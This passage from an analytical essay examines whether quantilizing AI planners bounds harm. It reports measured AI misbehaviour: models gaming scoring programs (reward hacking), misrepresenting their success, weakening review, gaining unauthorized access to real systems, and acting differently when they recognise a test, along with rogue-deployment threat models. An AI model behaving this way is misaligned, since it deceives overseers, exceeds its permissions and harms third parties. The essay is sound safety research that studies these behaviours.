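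But Shenfeld and colleagues state their main result for a divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs. Plans that the starting model almost never produces barely affect this average, however probable training has made them, so we can infer little about M from it.

The changes are also concentrated in a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and trained models token by token. Depending on the training method, more than 83% or more than 98% of positions barely changed. Where a position did change, the trained model's new first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

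Even a few changes can produce a large M. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues let the base model write its answers but replaced about 38 tokens per answer with the trained model's choices. Accuracy on contest problems rose from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's level. If each of the 38 choices were only twice as probable under the trained model as under the base model, all 38 together would be about 275 billion times as probable.

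### Many texts, one plan

These figures overstate how much the plan itself has changed, because one plan can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Suppose a plan has 300 sentences, and the base model is equally likely to phrase each one in either of two ways. If training makes the model always choose the first phrasing, the density ratio for the resulting text is 2^300, a log ratio of 208 nats. That is nearly as large as the shift Zhu and colleagues measured, although the plan is the same.

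In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) retrained a small language model after replacing the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of its training data. The probability of the model beginning an answer with "Okay" at the usual place fell 300,000-fold, from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But its reasoning worked about equally well after either word. It solved 37.2% of the test problems when made to open with "Chicken" and 38.3% when made to open with "Okay."

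To remove the effect of wording, one can group the texts into kinds of plan. If every text t is at most M times as probable under the planner, then for any kind A,

π(A) = Σ π(t) ≤ M Σ γ(t) = Mγ(A),

where the sums run over the texts in A. Grouping can therefore lower M but never raise it.

When Wang and colleagues made the base model open with "Okay," its accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, less than a fivefold increase. In a second model, the probability of a different opening rose from 0.04 to 0.58, or about 15-fold. If most of the gain comes from choosing to think the problem through, M for that choice is at most about 7 in the first model and 25 in the second.

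*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Training changed the probability of the opening approach 11 to 16 times as much as the probability of the steps that carried it out. On such problems, it would make sense to compare the approaches that planners and people choose rather than every word they write.

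Success rates also give much smaller ratios than texts do. When Zhu and colleagues started both models from the same errors in a programming task, the trained model recovered and succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%, a ratio of 1.7.

But a low ratio for each kind of plan preserves the guarantee only if a plan's harm depends on its kind alone. Suppose people and a planner both propose reorganizing a database in 5% of cases, so the ratio for this kind is 1. If people nearly always make a backup first and the planner seldom does, the planner's proposals can still be far more harmful. The designers have to group plans with and without a backup separately, which requires them to know that backups matter, whereas the original bound requires no such knowledge.

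Sorting plans by how they read may not be enough either. Meng and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, replacing about 29 tokens per answer in the trained model's output with the base model's choices. Accuracy fell from about 25% to 8%, even though most of the replacements looked reasonable and many meant nearly the same as the originals. Some differences that look like wording therefore affect whether the model reaches the right answer.

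### The comparison with people

A trained model's distance from its base model is not its distance from people. If the trained model makes a plan at most M₁ times as probable as the base model does, and the base model makes it at most M₂ times as probable as people do, then

M ≤ M₁ × M₂.

The experiments on language models concern only M₁. M₂ may be large or infinite, because a base model imitates people imperfectly and may produce plans that no person would.

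Base models also learn from text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one part of their model's training data, so the habit of opening with "Okay", which reinforcement learning strengthened, came at least partly from machine-written text. A model could stay very close to such a base model and still reason in a way that was never typical of people.

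Some valuable plans are also clearly unlikely to come from people. Hassabis reports that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices. Suppose people had made 10,000 serious, independent attempts at this problem without finding the method. Their chance of finding it would probably be below 3 in 10,000 per attempt, so a planner that found it reliably would have a density ratio of at least 3,300, and possibly far higher.

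Other machine proposals are closer to human ones. Hassabis also describes a DeepMind research assistant that independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that scientists had spent years developing. People would rarely have proposed it in an afternoon, but if the base distribution consists of what experts propose after years of work, M for such a hypothesis may be modest. Thousands of samples from that distribution would be hard to collect, however.

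To find out whether M is small enough, researchers would have to give people and a planner the same tasks, sort both sets of plans by approach and likely effects, and compare how often each kind occurs. The rare harmful kinds matter most, because the average difference across common plans could be small even if the planner proposed one dangerous kind a million times as often as people do.

Such a comparison can show that M is large much more easily than it can show that M is small. If a kind of plan makes up 1% of the planner's proposals and never appears among 10,000 human ones, M is probably at least 33, but the data set no upper limit on M. Suppose instead that people propose some harmful kind of plan once in a million plans, and researchers want to show that the planner proposes it at most 100 times as often. They need about 30,000 proposals from the planner without a single case, which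 is feasible. But to establish the human rate, they need several million human plans or good records of how often people have done the same thing, and no such records exist for a kind of harm that people have never caused.

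## How much harm do planners propose, and does selection add to it?

A designer who can't show that a planner's proposals resemble people's can still use the bound E_π[c]/q, which only requires the planner's own proposals to do little harm on average. If one proposal in 100,000 leads to disaster and q is 0.1, the probability of disaster is at most one in 10,000. If 30% of proposals lead to disaster, the bound is 3, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

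On some tests, capable models exploit flaws in their tasks in at least 30% of runs. Serious damage is much rarer, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it happens. Selection can increase or reduce harm. In the experiment closest to this question, strong selection raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about half with one scoring model and lowered it by a quarter with another.

### When high scores come only from harm

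Picking at random can't help if doing harm is the only way to score well. Suppose the proxy is so bad that every plan in the top 10% is a disaster. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes a disaster every time, just as a maximizer would. This is consistent with the theorem, because at least 10% of the base distribution must then be disastrous, so the limit on the chance of disaster is at least 100%.

If only the very top of the ranking is harmful, the outcome depends on q, as in the earlier example of good answers, mediocre answers and hacks. A variant that picks among all plans scoring within 10% of the maximum is more likely to have only harmful plans to choose from, since few legitimate plans may come that close to an inflated score. One suggested remedy is to ensure that some safe plan can score near the maximum. For example, the designers could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one,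 and give the agent suitable machinery. If people can see one safe way to do the job, many similar ones probably exist.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) calculated how common bad options can be before random choice stops helping. Their agent moves between states and usually observes the true reward. A few states are "corrupt", meaning that a sensor fault or a bug can make them look perfect when they are worthless. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

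Let ρ be the share of states that are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states clears any threshold δ. At most ρ/(1 − δ) of the eligible states are then corrupt, and the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − ρ/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ρ, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √ρ)² out of a possible 1:

| Share of states that are corrupt (ρ) | Best threshold (δ) | Guaranteed average reward |
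|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.09 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward even in the first row, because one corrupt state is enough to attract it.

Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilizing agents on small grids with one corrupt square and one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each. With four goals, a random choice among the high-scoring squares should average 0.72, and the agents got between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal, a random choice should average 0.45, but the agents got only 0.05 to 0.38. A standard learning agent got 0.03 or less on every grid because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square.

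The guarantee depends on sampling states. Everitt and colleagues warn that sampling high-scoring policies instead may not help, because many policies can collect their reward from the same corrupt state. A planner that returns many versions of one scheme creates the same problem. Everitt and colleagues propose sampling among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, but they consider this impractical.

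### How often models exploit their tasks

Researchers have the most data on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated or tried to in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a second set, about AI research, the rate was about 30%. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

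METR's best guess at the reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts, in 16 of 20 when METR told it not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 when METR presented the work as helping medical researchers. Asked afterward whether one such plan matched the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

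People working on METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. This is still good evidence that a planner's proposals can contain far more of one kind of misbehavior than human attempts at the same tasks.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports that later models cheat at high rates too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one METR task set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on its main set of software tasks.

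It is less clear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Rogero cites three comparisons. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite. Rogero also reports that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. This is a problem for designers, because they use strong planners to solve hard problems.

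The true rates may also be higher than the measured ones. METR compared two methods of finding cheating in runs by an earlier Claude model. Together the methods found five cases, but only two turned up in both.

### Serious harm in tests and real use

METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign, because the models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. A designer could assign such exploits a harm of 0.001 and disasters a harm of 1. The bound on expected harm might then be acceptable even with an exploit rate of 30%, if disasters are rare enough.

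*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for more serious behavior in 8,600 real coding sessions. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organization, counted misbehavior as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. In a public collection of sessions, the agent severely weakened monitoring or review in 1.9% of cases and severely misrepresented its success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. A rate from one group of users may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

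*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives still lower figures from monitoring: the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one model output, and a plan may take many. If each plan takes 200, up to 2% of plans could involve getting around a restriction. The same model took destructive actions 18–25% of the time in coding tests where the evaluators had written the start of its output.

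Putting these rates into the bound gives:

| Behavior | Rate | Limit with q = 0.1 | Limit with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by Opus 4.6 on an early METR task set | about 80% | vacuous | vacuous |
| Cheating by o3 on AI research tasks | about 30% | vacuous | vacuous |
| Severe weakening of review in public coding sessions | 1.9% | 19% | vacuous |
| Cheating by o3 on software tasks | 0.7% | 7% | 70% |
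| Getting around restrictions, Mythos Preview (per completion) | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | under 1% |

Even the lower rates allow little selection. With q = 0.01, only the last row gives a limit that a cautious designer might accept, and it covers a single completion.

Breaking into other organizations' computers is closer to the kind of harm the theorem is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened during security tests in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

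The rate depends heavily on which transcripts one counts:

| Transcripts counted | Severe incidents | Rate | Limit with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 481 million searched | 4 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| The 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 23,000 |
| The 141,000 security-test transcripts first searched for possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 470 |

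A designer whose planner will do security work should use something like the last row. A planner that writes school timetables may be much safer, but the first row is not good evidence of that, because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

Anthropic's later report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less severe actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These examples confirm that models propose and carry out such plans outside artificial exercises, but they don't provide the rate needed for the bound.

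Minor exploits and serious harm can have the same motive. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero also reports that models often escalate when developers block an easier way to cheat. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete its tasks, though Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. A high rate of harmless cheating is therefore some reason to worry about serious harm, especially if the planner will have more access in use than in testing.

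The risk of the worst outcomes has been judged only in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the agents AI companies use internally could launch a small "rogue deployment," in which agents operate without anyone knowing, and that they might have a reason to do so. Neither judgment includes a number that can be divided by q. A 0.01-quantilizer would limit the risk to one in 10,000 if "very low" means one in a million, but only to one in 10 if it means one in 1,000.

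A rate measured in tests may also overstate or understate the rate in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose improved their results, and telling them a false purpose made their results worse. Test rates like those in the table may therefore overstate the harm in a planner's ordinary proposals.

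Recognizing a test could also make a model behave better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But the card does little to estimate how the recognition changed the model's behavior, so a designer can't correct the measured rates for this effect.

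### What selection adds

The factor 1/q is a worst case that occurs only if the harmful proposals rank at the top. Whether they do depends on where the proposals come from. In Carey's hopping-robot experiment, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true goal was to stay up and move ahead. Quantilizing worked well there because people who leaned further also tended to hop better. The same ranking would be useless if the proposals came from a planner that had already learned to lean until it fell over.

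For planners that cheat, a lot depends on whether the score has a ceiling. On the research tasks, METR found some of the cheating by inspecting unusually high scores, so a successful exploit could outrank honest work there, although many attempts to cheat failed. Suppose 0.7% of a planner's runs are successful cheats that outscore everything else. A 0.01-quantilizer then cheats 70% of the time. But if the score stops at full marks and half of all runs reach full marks honestly, a random choice among the top runs cheats only

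0.7 / 50.7 = 1.4%

of the time. Capping the score at what honest work can achieve is therefore a cheap precaution. It works only if honest success is common, however. Rogero cites a review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark, in which an auditor model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A random choice among those successes would pick a retrieved solution 63% of the time.

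Research on stronger selection has mostly used best-of-n. In a common design developed by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, one "gold" reward model stands in for true quality, and researchers train weaker proxy models on its preferences. They found that selecting too strongly by the proxy score eventually lowers the gold score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The proxy score rose with n, while the gold score in some cases rose to a peak and then fell. When stronger selection by a proxy always lowered the gold score, the best choice was not to select at all.

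A simple calculation shows how the peak arises. Suppose an output's true quality equals its percentile in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. The average true quality of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

| Draws (n) | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

The best n is only 4. A quantilizer over the same outputs does somewhat better, averaging 0.69 when q is about 0.31, but its average also falls to zero once q is down to 0.05.

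Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case, in which higher proxy scores meant lower quality at the top of the ranking. They used a softer form of best-of-n that picks randomly among the n samples, favoring those with higher proxy scores. Even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%, a well-tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. Their tuning method requires true scores for some outputs, which are hard to get if the true score is supposed to include unknown harm.

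They also present a theorem that average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, such as quality changing direction at most once as the proxy score rises. As a counterexample, suppose harmful outputs lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy ranking and in its top 1%. Best-of-n then picks a harmful output 11% of the time at n = 1, 13% at n = 2, 9% at n = 7 and 63% at n = 100. A team that compared only n = 2 and n = 7 would conclude that harder selection made the agent safer.

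*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies selection behind an imperfect safety filter. The system draws n responses, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one left. If a share p of responses are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe one with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this lower bound is 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500.

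Selection can favor unsafe responses even when their average score is lower. In a simulated example, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe responses score lower on average, but their scores vary five times as much, so the most overrated of them score higher than every safe response. As n rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. Because 2.5% of the responses that pass are unsafe, a 0.1-quantilizer over those responses would choose an unsafe one at most 25% of the time.

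With an actual language model, the effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a separate classifier judged which responses were unsafe. They ranked the same responses with two different reward models:

| | Unsafe choices, first reward model | Unsafe choices, second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One response drawn (n = 1) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
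| Best of 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Best of 256: no safe response passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Best of 256: an unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Since the responses and the filter were the same, the difference came only from how the reward models ranked the responses. With a worst-case ranking, best-of-256 could have chosen an unsafe response almost every time, and even the first reward model was far from that. With the second, best-of-256 chose unsafe responses less often than a random draw. A chi-squared penalty of the kind discussed earlier limited the increase in unsafe choices with the first reward model, but with the second, 8.7% of choices were unsafe under the penalty, more than with plain best-of-256.

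These results suggest that designers can often do better than the 1/q limit if they choose the scoring model well. But the responses were independent draws from an ordinary model. Wachi and colleagues exclude planners that use scores to guide their search, and expect that these may amplify a filter's mistakes more strongly. The experiment also tested how selection affects only a fairly common kind of harm. If one response in 100,000 were disastrous, the roughly 229,000 responses would contain only two or three disasters, too few to show where disasters tend to rank.

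### Measuring rare harm

To answer the question for a particular agent, researchers would need its planner, its proxy and tasks like those it will face. They would collect many proposals without carrying them out, rank them by the proxy, and have reviewers judge random samples from the whole set and from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Dividing the harm rate in each top group by the overall rate shows how much selection adds. A ratio near 1 means selection adds almost nothing, and a ratio near 1/q means it adds about as much as it could in the worst case. For the reasons given earlier, researchers shouldn't define harm using safety checks that the planner was trained against.

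Reviewing only the top-ranked proposals takes much less work than showing that disasters are rare enough among all the planner's proposals. Suppose the designers want to limit a 0.01-quantilizer's disaster rate to one in 10,000. If they rely on the 1/q bound, they must show that at most one proposal in a million is disastrous, which takes about three million reviews without a single disaster. If they review only the top 1%, they need about 30,000 reviews without a disaster, though they still have to generate and rank three million proposals. However, the result holds only for the proxy used in the ranking, while the 1/q bound holds for any proxy.

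Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts, so reviewing three million proposals may be feasible with automated help. But Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, which are easy to describe. Disasters that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and some may not be visible in the plan itself. In Taylor's stock-trading example, a reviewer would see a million ordinary purchases and sales and would probably not notice that they spell out a program.
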